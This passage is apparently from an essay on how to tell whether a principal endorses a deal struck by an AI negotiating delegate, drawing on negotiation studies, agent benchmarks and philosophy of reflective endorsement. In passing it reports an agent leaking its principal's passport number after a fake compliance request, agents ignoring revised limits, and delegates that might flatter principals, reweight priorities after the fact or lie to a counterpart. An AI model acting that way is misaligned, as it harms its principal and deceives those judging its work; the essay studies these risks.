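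In all six experiments the people who had negotiated did less work.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Average without negotiating | Average after negotiating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 | Counting letters (strings correct) | 34.2 | 24.7 | −28% |
| 2 | 162 | Writing essays (words) | 132.6 | 96.4 | −27% |
| 3 | 259 | Moving sliders (placed correctly) | 44.0 | 37.9 | −14% |
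| 4 | 190 | Counting letters, half after meeting in person | 26.4 | 21.5 | −19% |
| 5 | 188 | Counting letters, after a three-issue negotiation | 29.6 | 23.9 | −19% |
| 6 | 232 | Moving items (number moved) | 40.7 | 31.0 | −24% |

In the first experiment the gap was about .4 of a standard deviation, a modest effect by the usual conventions. In the third and sixth it was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as the wage people had expected. But six results in the same direction, across different tasks and with both students and online workers, are hard to explain by chance. The difference in effort cannot come from differences in personality either, because Hart and Schweitzer chose at random who negotiated.

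The fifth experiment is the most informative about feelings because it included questions from the SVI. The contract covered three issues and left room for trades, and the employer's final offer was the same whether or not the participant had bargained for it. Those who had bargained rated the process higher (3.31 out of 7, compared with 2.87) and felt they had more power over the contract (3.00 compared with 1.70). They rated the outcome almost the same (3.28 compared with 3.30). As research on procedural justice would lead one to expect, having a say in the contract improved people's opinion of the process without changing their opinion of what they got.

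They nevertheless did about a fifth less work. When Hart and Schweitzer examined several attitudes together, neither the process rating nor the outcome rating was significantly related to effort. Perceived conflict, meaning how far participants saw the employer as a competitor with opposing interests, was strongly related to it. Each extra point on the seven-point conflict scale was associated with five to six fewer correct strings. The SVI questions were not very reliable in this study (.59 for the process, and a correlation of only .21 between the two questions about the outcome), which would hide weak relationships. Even so, a rise in one kind of subjective value did not come with more effort.

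*Getting to less* therefore counts against assuming that people who are pleased with the process will treat the deal well, but it supports Curhan and Elfenbein's broader point that feelings change what a deal is worth. The employer ended up with less from the same contract because of how the employee saw the relationship. One of the conflict questions, about wanting to work with the other person again, is close to the SVI's questions about the relationship.

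The evidence that effort dropped is stronger than the evidence that conflict explains the drop. Participants answered the questions after the task, so some who had done little may have described the employer as a competitor to justify their low effort. The employer's scripts were also brusque. In two of the experiments, the employer opened by proposing to "get this over with" and, if the participant held out, said that the choice was 250 or nothing. Hart and Schweitzer report that a friendlier style reduced the harm in a supplementary study, so the problem may be less negotiation itself than negotiating with someone unpleasant.

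*Beyond negotiated outcomes* describes a similar drawback of anger. Negotiators made concessions to an angry opponent of equal power but then covertly sabotaged that opponent, and feelings of mistreatment explained the link between the anger and the sabotage. Someone who judged the angry party's success by the deal's terms alone would have missed the sabotage.

When applied to a delegated deal, these studies are mostly about the counterpart's feelings. If the tenant's delegate wore the landlord down over the repainting, the landlord might hire the cheapest painter, and the tenant would get a worse flat on the same lease. Her own rating, given the day after the agreement, would not reflect this. A developer who took the economic argument for subjective value seriously would therefore have to survey counterparts as well as principals, assuming people resent a harsh AI negotiator as they do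 a harsh human one.

### A year in the job

Being content to live with a deal comes closer to endorsing it than doing well in the next negotiation or working hard for the other side. In *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009) surveyed people about their job offer negotiations and asked about the job a year later. Those who had reported greater subjective value were more satisfied with their pay and the job, and less inclined to leave. Their negotiated economic outcomes had no apparent effect on any of these, which surprised the researchers.

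This result is striking because one would expect people who negotiated better pay to be happier with it. But a survey can fail to detect a real effect, especially when a larger sum is not a better deal for the person who gets it. A high salary may come with long hours or require living in an expensive city. People also tend to compare their pay with their colleagues', and someone who wins a good package from a generous employer may find that their colleagues have one too.

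The link with subjective value could have several causes. Perhaps the good start itself made people happier, by giving them trust in the employer that partly survived later disappointments. Or perhaps employers who treat candidates decently also treat their staff decently, and the negotiation showed people early on how they would be treated. In that case the feelings did not cause the happiness, but they reflected something true about the job that was not in the contract, which would make them more useful as a sign of a good deal.

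A principal who delegates would lose much of this information. The tenant already knows her landlord, but someone who rents from a stranger through an AI system never sees how the landlord behaves when asked for something, so her rating can reflect only the terms and the delegate's account of the conversation. The link Curhan and colleagues found for job offers might therefore be weaker for delegated deals, even if the ratings were just as high.

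### From contentment to endorsement

The argument from this evidence to endorsement is that subjective value predicts whether people will stay content with a deal and willing to keep it, and that lasting contentment is a form of approval. If both claims are true, a high rating soon after the deal is an early sign that the principal will approve of it.

The first step has to account for temperament, because a cheerful person may rate a negotiation highly and, a year later, a job highly, even if neither rating reflects much about the deal. Temperament lasts long enough to affect both ratings. *The Importance of Being An Optimist* measured optimism repeatedly in a large sample of MBA students and found that it was stable over time and in changing circumstances.

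The SVI's validation suggests a limit to how much temperament can explain, since no personality trait correlated with any SVI score by more than .20. If a trait correlated at .20 with subjective value and at .50 with job satisfaction a year later, and nothing else connected subjective value to job satisfaction, those two would correlate at only .10 (.20 × .50). But the validation sample was small and had negotiated a classroom exercise, and questionnaires on broad traits measure optimism only indirectly. Some people also tick higher numbers on any questionnaire, which could strengthen the correlation between subjective value and job satisfaction.

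The studies that avoid this problem use measures further from endorsement. In the two-round experiment, the later measure was performance rather than another rating, so a habit of giving high ratings could not have produced the link. But performance in a second negotiation does not show whether someone approves of the first agreement. Job satisfaction is much closer to approval, but it is also the measure most easily influenced by temperament.

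Inertia affects the second step, since people stay in jobs they dislike because looking for another is tiring and may fail. The job-offer study partly guards against this problem because it measured satisfaction as well as the intention to leave, and people who feel stuck can still say they are dissatisfied. If it had only counted who was still there after a year, inertia would be a serious rival explanation.

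However, some people who are stuck may persuade themselves that they are satisfied. *Positive Illusions* (2005) reports two year-long studies that followed graduating students as they looked for full-time work. The students' preferences changed more over the year than they realised, and those who wrongly believed they had wanted the same things all along were more satisfied with the outcome. These students also received more job offers, so they may have had other reasons to be pleased. But the finding suggests that some people are content with what they got partly because they have forgotten they once wanted something else.

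A defender of Curhan and Elfenbein's view can reply that this asks too much. People's preferences change as they live with their choices, and there is no obvious reason why the old ones should take priority. The tenant who wanted a short lease in spring and is glad of a long one by winter may have discovered that she likes staying put, and need not be deceiving herself. Contentment over a year is also harder to produce by clever presentation than a good rating on the day. It rests on experience, such as paying the rent and seeing the new paint every morning, that no summary of the facts could have given her beforehand. If she would still choose to stay when she could easily leave, it seems pedantic to say that she has not approved of the lease.

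This reply is convincing about the consequences of a deal. After a year in the flat, the tenant would know whether the fixed term got in the way of her work and whether the repainting was worth having, which are among the facts that reflective endorsement requires. If early ratings predicted her opinion at that point, they would be useful evidence of approval, and better than a rating that faded within a week.

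The reply is weaker about the alternatives, because living with a deal does not reveal what else was on offer. The tenant could spend 18 contented months in the flat without learning that the landlord would have accepted $1,850 for a year. People in the job-offer study could likewise be satisfied with their pay for a year without knowing how much more the employer would have paid. Their satisfaction is compatible with endorsement, but also with an objection they would raise if they knew. If the tenant heard about the $1,850 in her tenth month and still did not wish she had taken it, that would be stronger evidence that she endorsed the deal, but none of these studies tested whether satisfaction lasts after such a discovery.

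## The view that a deal should be scored against the principal's priorities

Someone could also judge the tenant's lease by listing what she wants from a lease and how much each part matters to her, then calculating how well the terms meet those wishes. They would not need to ask how she feels about the lease. Negotiation analysts recommend this method, and most builders of tests for AI negotiators use some version of it.

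The method comes from decision analysis, which splits a difficult choice into parts that a person can judge one at a time. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out the mathematics for choices with several goals in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), and Raiffa applied the approach to bargaining in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). His later book *Negotiation Analysis*, according to the Program on Negotiation's page on it, starts with an ideal case in which the parties exchange full and truthful information, find joint gains and divide them fairly, and then moves away from that ideal step by step. Even in the ideal case, the parties must be able to state what they want.

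Economists have a further reason to judge a delegate by its results. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe the demand for AI agents as derived demand, meaning that people want an agent for what it gets them, just as they hire a van to move house. The researchers also expect users to trade off the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves. The tenant might therefore accept a slightly worse lease to avoid haggling, and a score for the lease alone would leave out the saved effort.

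### From wishes to a score

The simplest scoring rule is additive. An analyst scores the terms on each issue, usually from 0 for the worst settlement under consideration to 100 for the best. The analyst then multiplies each score by a weight for that issue and adds the products:

total score = (rent weight × rent score) + (length weight × length score) + (repainting weight × repainting score)

The weights add up to 1, so the total also runs from 0 to 100.

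Suppose the rents under consideration range from $1,800 to $2,050, and each $2.50 below $2,050 earns one point. The tenant's $1,900 rent scores 60, and the $1,850 in the landlord's other terms scores 80. She prefers a shorter lease, so 12 months scores 90 and 18 months scores 40. Repainting scores 100, and no repainting scores 0.

To find the weights, the analyst might ask her to imagine a lease that is worst on all three issues and say which issue she would improve first. She picks the rent, and the analyst gives that improvement 100 points. If she values the best length at 60 points and repainting at 40, the analyst divides each number by the total of 200 and gets weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

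| Issue | Weight | Score of her lease | Weighted | Score of the other terms | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| Length | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | 90 | 27 |
| Repainting | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 62 | | 67 |

By this count, her delegate should have taken the landlord's other terms. Under the weights, each point of the total is worth $5 a month in rent, so her lease would have been as good as the other at $1,875 a month.

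A delegate could use the same table to judge packages the principal never considered. She would pay at most $2,000 for an 18-month lease with repainting, and that lease scores 42 points. Moving out must therefore be worth about 42 points to her, so the delegate can work out that she should pay no more than $1,975 for 12 months without repainting.

But suppose she cares more about the paint than about the length of the lease, so that repainting has a weight of 0.3 and length 0.2. Although the flat and the terms are unchanged, her lease now scores 68 and the other terms 58. To match her lease's score, the landlord would have to offer the 12-month lease at $1,800.

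A much smaller change would also reverse the result. If rent stays at 0.5, the two leases tie when length is weighted at about 0.27 and repainting at about 0.23. If the tenant has never considered whether to weight length at 0.30 or 0.26, she has not settled which lease is better for her.

A weight only makes sense for a particular range, so asking the tenant how important each issue is would not be enough. Rent may be her greatest concern in general, but if every available lease cost between $1,890 and $1,910, rent should have little influence on her choice. The additive rule also assumes that the trade she would make between two issues doesn't depend on the third. This assumption easily fails for leases, since fresh paint is worth more to a tenant who will live with it for longer. Keeney and Raiffa give more complicated formulas for such cases, but these require the tenant to answer more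 questions.

### Tests that assign the priorities

Most tests of AI negotiators avoid these difficulties by telling the agent what everything is worth. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, used a chip-trading game like the one in *Choose Your Agent*. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values for the other colours, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. A player's holdings were worth the total of that player's values for the chips they held. If a player who valued blue at 20 cents sold a blue chip for a green one to a player who valued blue at 90 cents, the seller gained 30 cents and the buyer 40.

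The researchers paid the 216 human participants according to their gains, so the participants had a reason to want what the scoring scheme rewarded. They then gave AI models the same starting positions. In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the highest possible total gain and groups of AI agents achieved 62%. The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. People and models reached these similar totals through different behaviour. People proposed trades that looked fairer but that others rejected more often, while the models made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted. A principal who cared about fair dealing could not have seen this difference from the totals.

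*When LLM Agents Negotiate* scores bargaining between firms. A seller with production costs of 30 per unit negotiates a quantity and a payment with a buyer who resells at 60 and who alone knows whether demand is high or low. The seller's profit is the payment minus the production costs, and the buyer's is the expected revenue minus the payment. A seller who accepts 1,100 for 40 units loses 100, even if the conversation was pleasant.

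The researchers compared nine models with an equilibrium, a calculation of what two fully rational firms would do given what each knows. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium.

| Models | Average rounds | Share of highest joint profit | Share after discounting for delay | Contracts that lost one side money |
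|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

The last column is the best argument for scoring deals this way. A simple profit check would have caught every losing contract without the firm needing anyone's opinion of the deal.

The profit columns are harder to use because they depend on how costly delay is. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-Max both achieved 98.7% before discounting, but 79.3% and 50.8%, respectively, after it. The researchers treat the discount as a stress test and do not claim that it measures what waiting costs a real firm, since a round between AI agents takes seconds. A firm choosing between these two models would first have to decide how much delay matters to it.

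The study also found that a firm can gain by giving its agent a different degree of patience from its own. The best instructions for an agent may therefore differ from the principal's true priorities, and in that case the instructions are the wrong standard for scoring the deal. The study avoids this problem because it fixes the payoffs in advance. For the same reason, it measures how well agents pursue a goal but not how well they would learn one from a principal.

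### Duties checked by rule

A principal may also have priorities about how the delegate behaves. Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench tests agents on five duties from the law of agency: loyalty, obedience to the principal's instructions about authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. It has 1,764 scenarios in 18 areas of everyday life, from refunds to salaries. A program checks each agent's actions and messages against fixed rules.

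In one scenario, a patient wants to reduce a hospital bill of $5,450. His agent may agree to $2,650 or less on its own, must ask him about anything between that and $3,600, and may never go higher. It must get his permission before sharing his pay stubs, and it must not mention that he has just inherited money. The program can check all this without judging anyone's tone, for instance by searching the agent's messages for the size of the inheritance.

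In 92% of scenarios, a simple rule-based agent got the right outcome, which was sometimes to walk away, without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The task was therefore feasible, but the 17 AI models' success rates ranged from 6% to 75%. These models were open-weight and of modest size, so the strongest commercial systems might do better.

Of the agreements that breached a duty, 29% still left the principal better off than his limit, so an additive score for the terms would have counted them as gains. In another of Liu's examples, the other side's message contained a fake compliance request, and the agent replied with its principal's passport number and home address. A good settlement would hardly make up for that, and few people would think to list keeping their passport number private among their priorities until an agent had disclosed it.

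Rules can catch such failures only if someone anticipated them. Liu's program looks for particular names and numbers, so an agent that paraphrased a secret could go undetected. Instructions can also change partway through a negotiation. In 30% of the situations, the principal set a stricter limit midway, and 13% of the agreements that followed met only the old limit, even though the new one was a plain number, which is much easier to follow than a vague wish.

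Liu's scenarios are also simpler than the tenant's lease because each one concerns a single quantity, which for rent renewals is the monthly rent. If $1,850 was the lowest rent available and $2,000 was the tenant's limit, her delegate captured $100 of a possible $150, or 67%. If the program also counted length and repainting, using the weights in the table, the share would be 80% (20 of a possible 25 points). Swapping the weights for length and repainting would make her lease the better of the two and raise the share to 100%.

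### Resistance to mood and flattery

On this view, a satisfaction rating is useful only as far as it corresponds to the deal's score. Anyone who values feelings for their own sake can add them to the list of issues and give them a weight.

The main strength of a score is that it stays the same when only the principal's mood or the delegate's report changes. With the weights in the table, the lease scores 62 whatever the tenant's mood and however her delegate describes it. A developer who trained delegates on such scores would reward better terms rather than glowing reports.

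Scores also work for deals that nobody has experienced. In Project Swap, in which AI agents traded books for employees, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. The employees could not have reported how they felt about dozens of trades that never took place, but a written list of priorities applies to all of them.

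This protection depends on who chooses the weights and when. If the tenant's delegate summarised her wishes after the deal, it could give repainting 0.3 and length 0.2, then correctly calculate that the deal had beaten the alternative by 68 to 58. This is a practical risk because the system that interviews the principal is often the one that bargains for her. In Project Deal, for example, Anthropic turned each participant's interview with Claude into the instructions for that person's agent. To keep flattery out of the score, a developer would at least have to fix the weights before the bargaining starts and stop the delegate from changing them. Even then, the tenant's mood during the interview could affect her answers. If she had spent that morning scrubbing mould off the bathroom wall, she might exaggerate how much she cares about paint.

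### Priorities learned in five minutes

Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, also shows how accurately an AI system can learn someone's priorities from a five-minute chat. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to an open trading floor, where it pitched the book and negotiated trades with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to get a book they would enjoy over the summer.

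The participants also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could compare their rankings with their agents'. Ten books make 45 pairs. An agent that agreed with its principal on 61% of them ordered about 27 pairs correctly, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. The agents had learned something about their principals' tastes, but their accuracy was only about a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

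The figure doesn't show how much the errors matter. It counts every wrong pair equally, although swapping a person's ninth and tenth choices probably does no harm and swapping the first and second may lose them their favourite. Some of the disagreement may also come from the principals. People who rank books they have not read are guessing how much they will enjoy them, and they might order several pairs differently a week later, in which case even a perfect interviewer would fall short of 100%.

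Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information. If so, better briefing would have helped more than better bargaining. Aldridge (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about markets in general in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, arguing that market design was once limited mainly by traders' rationality, later by their speed, and now by how many dimensions of their preferences participants can report.

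More text about a person would probably help. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave a language model people's past reviews on Amazon and Goodreads and had it predict what else they would choose. The model did about as well as a conventional recommendation system trained on around a million interactions. The researchers also used language models to extract thousands of product characteristics from the text, along with each person's stated preferences about them, and these predicted choices as well as the full text did. This is encouraging for additive scoring, which also treats a deal as a set of characteristics. But most tenants have renewed only a few leases, so they have left less evidence of their preferences than a keen reader who may have written dozens of reviews.

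A delegate can also ask more questions. *τ-Rec-Books* (2026), a test of agents that recommend books, held each request fixed and varied how much of it the agent learned at the start. On tasks that had a solution, agents succeeded 97.5% of the time when they had all the requirements, 75.6% when they had to ask for some, and 28.3% when the user never stated some of them. When instructed to ask questions, every agent succeeded on at least 93% of mixed tasks. When users never stated some requirements, the best results came from an agent that ruled out possibilities based on the suggestions users rejected. The tenant's delegate could do the same by showing her a few draft leases before it agreed to one. She might realise that she dislikes an 18-month term only when she sees it in a draft.

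All of these methods assume that the priorities already exist and that the difficulty is finding them. This is true by design in *τ-Rec-Books*, where each request has fixed requirements, but it is less certain for people. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people who chose the safer of two bets still put a higher price on the riskier one. If the tenant's answers reverse in this way, one method of questioning might give length a weight of 0.3 and another 0.2, and further interviews would not show which weight was correct.

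Defenders of scoring can reply that vague priorities are a reason to do the analysis, since it makes the principal think about trade-offs she would otherwise ignore. This is a good reply for large decisions such as buying a house, where a buyer may be glad to discover that she cares more about the garden than the kitchen. Defenders can also test whether the result depends on the uncertain weights. If the lease beat the alternative for every weight the tenant found plausible, her indecision would not matter. But the actual result reverses within a range of weights she could easily find plausible, so an honest analyst would have to report that her priorities do not determine which option is better.

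### Good treatment as an issue to score

The remaining difficulty is that some priorities are not about the terms. Additive scoring can include them in principle. Suppose the tenant gives good relations with her landlord a weight of 0.1 and reduces each of the other weights in the table by 10%. Her lease now has 55.8 points from its terms and the alternative has 60.3. If the delegate would have had to push the landlord hard to get the $1,850, relations might score 80 with the lease she has and 30 with the alternative. Her lease then scores slightly higher in total, with 63.8 points to 63.3.

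Someone has to supply the 80 and the 30. Anyone can read the rent off the lease, but the tenant's relationship with her landlord depends partly on how they both feel. The obvious way to measure that is to ask them questions much like those in the Subjective Value Inventory, but their answers will again depend on mood and on how the delegate described the conversation. An analyst could instead count observable things, such as how quickly the landlord replies or whether the delegate made threats. These measures are harder to inflate, but a landlord can reply promptly and still resent the tenant.

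The analyst could also score only the terms and leave out how the principal was treated. This keeps the score independent of mood, and it may omit very little for a supply contract between two large firms. But a tenant who regularly sees her landlord might have paid for good treatment, which the score would omit.

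## The view that endorsement takes an informed and considered judgement

The tenant said she was pleased before anyone told her about the $1,850. Someone who holds the third view can accept that she was sincere and that her pleasure was worth having. They would say that she has not yet approved of the lease, because approving is a kind of judging, and she has had neither the facts nor the occasion to judge. A calculation can't make that judgement for her either, because she could look at a table that ranks her lease second, with 62 points to the other's 67, and still decide to keep it.

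Philosophers differ over how much a person must know before her approval counts, and over whether she must reflect on the matter herself. The most relevant accounts are about free will, morality or a good life, so applying them to a delegated lease is an inference.

### Approving one's own desires

People want things, and they also want to have some desires and not others. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, compares two drug addicts who both always give in to their craving. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain, while the other doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for a preference about which desire to act on. The unwilling addict has one, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will, even though he wants the drug when he takes it.

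Suppose much of the tenant's pleasure is relief at having avoided an argument with her landlord. She dislikes conflict, but she also dislikes how often this makes her settle. Frankfurt would ask whether she wants her desire to avoid conflict to decide where she lives for the next year and a half. If she doesn't, she is pleased with the lease but sides against the desire it satisfied.

She could answer that question without knowing the landlord's other terms, so a tenant who wholeheartedly wants to avoid rows would pass the test even if she knew nothing about the $1,850. Frankfurt also allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and deceive themselves about them. That may be good enough for a theory of free will, but it is a low standard for endorsing a deal.

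In *Reflective endorsement*, a chapter of *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard requires more thought. A person who notices a desire can step back and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. If the desire survives her scrutiny, she has a reason. In one example, a lawyer could suppress a valid will so that a client's money goes to medical research instead of a worthless nephew. She would disapprove of herself for doing it, but she believes that people disapprove of injustice only because it usually does harm, and that this act would do none. On reflection, she therefore no longer treats her disapproval as a reason.

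Korsgaard uses the lawyer to expose a weakness in David Hume's theory of morals, but pleasure can lose its authority in the same way. If the tenant realised she was pleased mainly because her delegate had congratulated her in the summary, she might stop counting her pleasure in the lease's favour. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a similar case, in which Betty feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend.

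Korsgaard holds that what survives scrutiny depends on a person's practical identity, the description under which she values herself and finds her actions worth undertaking. If the tenant thinks of herself as free to move for work, the extra six months may count heavily against the lease. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it could simply observe. The usual answer is that a person has to act, and can't do so until she has settled on a reason. But the tenant's delegate has already signed, so she didn't have to make up her mind, and she may have no considered view of the lease until someone asks for it.

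Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) leaves the judgement to a better-informed version of the person. In the passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, along with faultless reasoning about means and ends. The improved person, A+, then says what he would want A to want if he were in A's actual circumstances. What A+ wants for himself would be a poor guide for A. For example, a fully informed tenant would have no use for a list of local rents, even though the actual tenant would find one useful.

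The tenant's adviser would know the landlord's limit and whether the tenant's job will take her elsewhere next year. The tenant can't consult this adviser, but she may well have the doubts that make people wish they could. Railton, quoted in *Ideal Decisions* (2005), says people wonder whether something they desire is really good for them when they feel they know too little about it, themselves or their world, or haven't thought properly about what they do know.

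Railton's standard is also the furthest from the tenant's own approval. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) describes it as the view that natural facts independent of subjective opinions make something good for a person. The lease could therefore be good for the tenant even if she would never approve of it. This makes A+ a better judge of her interests than of her endorsement. *Ideal Decisions* asks whether something is in a person's interest because the idealised self would choose it, or the idealised self would choose it because it is in the person's interest. Someone who only wants evidence about a deal doesn't need to settle this, since a better-informed tenant is more likely to be right about the deal in either case.

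### When satisfaction has authority

The philosopher Wayne Sumner comes closest to asking when to trust a satisfaction rating, because his account of welfare starts with satisfaction. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, identifies a person's welfare with authentic happiness, which means that she is satisfied with the conditions of her life and that her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Hawkins (2008), in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, points out that this satisfaction has two parts, a judgement that her life meets her own standards and a feeling of being fulfilled by it.

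In an earlier article, *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), Sumner writes that his life goes well for him when he can endorse it in terms of his own priorities. This resembles the additive score, except that he denies that getting what one wants is enough. Suppose the tenant had told her delegate that she would like the building insulated one day, and the landlord insulated it years after she had moved away. A scorer could award points for this even if she never heard about it. Sumner thinks that something makes a person's life better or worse only if it affects her experience in some way.

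Experience alone isn't enough for him either. In *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, Petersen (2008) discusses the standard example of a deceived businessman, who dies content because he believes that his family loves him and his firm is thriving. In fact his wife has cheated on him, his children are nice to him so they can borrow the car, and his partner has been embezzling, so the life he approves of isn't the one he has.

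Sumner's information requirement is milder than this example might suggest. On Petersen's reading, a person needs information only about the parts of her life that clearly matter to her, and she has enough when nothing further would change her evaluation. The tenant's ignorance of the $1,850 therefore disqualifies her rating only if learning about it would change that rating. Sumner doesn't prescribe how a person should react to new information. Once the businessman knows, he may call his life a farce or say that it was great anyway.

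The autonomy requirement concerns the standards by which people judge whether they are satisfied. Sumner's examples include the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife. Indoctrination or exploitation may have lowered their expectations. They may have their facts right, but Sumner objects that they never had the opportunity to form values of their own.

Sumner treats a person's satisfaction as authoritative when she is suitably informed and there is no evidence that someone has distorted her standards. On this view, ratings can count as evidence unless something undermines them, and a developer can look for things that would. The delegate's messages show what it told the tenant before she answered. The developer can give her a missing fact and ask again, or check whether the delegate lowered her expectations, say by warning her of a $2,200 rent that the landlord had never mentioned. Deeper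 distortions of her values would be much harder to find.

Petersen thinks the information requirement is too strict for a theory of welfare. In one of his cases, a stranger points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy, and you wouldn't have been afraid if you had known. Because your terror came from a false belief, Sumner apparently can't count it as making you worse off at the time, which is hard to accept. In another case, you have time to visit only one of two dying acquaintances. One wrongly believes that you like him and would be very happy to see you. The other knows that you don't like him and would be slightly cheered. If only authentic happiness matters, the deceived man's happiness counts for nothing.

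A delegate that could send either a flattering report or an honest one would face a similar choice. Petersen argues persuasively that the deceived man's happiness is worth something, and so is a flattered principal's. But a developer can count the principal's pleasure as a benefit without counting it as approval of the deal. Sumner's conditions can be good conditions for endorsement even if they fail as a complete theory of welfare.

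Petersen also considers a businessman who would rather not know. The tenant might likewise ask her delegate never to tell her what other terms the landlord would have accepted. This could be a sensible way to live with a lease, and she might endorse the policy after careful thought. But her rating of the lease would still not show what she would think of it if she knew those terms.

### Four ways for a rating to mislead

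The $1,850 example shows only one way that ignorance can make a high rating misleading. The tenant may have missed a clause that forbids subletting, which will matter if she has to move for work. Or the delegate may have got the terms by falsely telling the landlord that she had an offer on another flat. She might like the rent but be ashamed of how she came to have it. A follow-up that gave her only the terms and the alternatives would not reveal the lie.

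A principal can also be pleased because she had hoped for very little. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants adjust to what is available without their choosing it. The fox in the fable, for example, decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. A tenant whose last two landlords ignored her calls may be delighted by one who promises a coat of paint, even if she knows every fact about the lease.

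Elster suggests that a want cannot be the product of necessity if the person is free to do otherwise. If the tenant could still switch to the $1,850 lease and chose to keep her own, she would not just be making the best of what she had. This check is reasonable in ordinary cases, but Hawkins describes people for whom it would fail. Celie, in Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, stays for years with a husband who beats her and calls her stupid, although she always has the power to leave. She has come to believe him, so she does not see how much better her life could be.

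Hawkins argues that Sumner's autonomy requirement addresses the social origins of people's values but leaves out attitudes with deep psychological roots. Information can correct someone's low estimate of the housing market but may do little to change her poor opinion of herself. Few lease renewals involve anything so serious, but a tenant who thinks that people like her don't get to bargain might approve of a poor lease even when she knows all the facts. Experiments on expectations can measure how much ratings rise when people hope for less, but they can't establish what this tenant should have hoped for.

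Ratings can also understate endorsement. Suppose rents have risen across the city and the delegate renews the lease at $1,980, after the landlord opened at $2,200. The tenant resents the rent and gives the deal 2 out of 7. But she has seen what other flats cost and would tell the delegate to sign again. Sumner recalls that his leg muscles hurt badly after his first marathon, and says he would have felt cheated without the pain because it reminded him of what he had done. Unlike him, the tenant gets no satisfaction from what she resents, and only judges that the lease meets her standards in a bad year.

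On Sumner's account she is not happy with the lease, because happiness requires the feeling as well as the judgement. Endorsement requires only the judgement, so anyone who uses his conditions to interpret ratings has to separate judgement from feeling, which the SVI's instrumental score does not do.

Finally, a principal may feel nothing about a deal that she would readily defend. Frankfurt notes that someone can want a thing without feeling anything at the prospect of it. If the delegate renews the tenant's contents insurance with the same cover for $12 less, she may rate the deal 4 out of 7 because she has no feelings about insurance. If asked whether she approves, though, she would say "of course." Such cases could be common among small deals, and a developer would be wrong to read a row of 4s from them as lukewarm approval.

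### Objections to idealised judgement

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) is a well-known attack on fully informed advisers like Railton's. In a review, Norlin (1995) finds two lines of argument in it. One is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, but an adviser who fully understood her options might need emotional capacities that she lacks, so she might have no reason to care what the adviser wanted for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would want it.

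Rosati also argues that the adviser could not exist. Someone may have to choose between a life spent attending to other people's feelings and one spent ignoring them, and her choice will determine which sensibilities she develops. Fully appreciating each life takes a different sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that the adviser would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

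Norlin replies that Rosati shows that the adviser is hard to imagine but not impossible, and that her arguments affect only accounts that require full information. They leave room for an account based on what a person can know. Rosati herself appeals to ordinary conditions in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Beaulieu (1997) defends the full-information account, arguing that it can deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be if a person's ideals count among her motives.

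The appeal to limited information is enough for the lease. The tenant can compare 12 months with 18 without changing as a person, much as Norlin's ice-cream eater can compare licorice with peach. The appeal is less convincing for a deal that would change the principal, such as a job in another country. No briefing could fully show her how she would see the move after five years there had changed her.

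David Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) raises a difficulty that affects small deals too. Richard Brandt had proposed that a rational desire is one that survives repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Velleman replied that the same facts can be represented in many ways, which move people differently, and that none of these is uniquely correct. The landlord's other terms are cheaper by $50 a month, which is also $600 a year, or 2.6%. The tenant may mind losing $600 much more than she minds losing 2.6%. Whoever briefs her has to choose how to describe the saving, and the delegate's developer has an interest in that choice.

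A defender of considered judgement could present the difference to the tenant in all three ways. If she gives the same verdict each time, her verdict does not depend on the wording. If she doesn't, she has no settled verdict on the lease, and recording that would be better than picking one of her answers.

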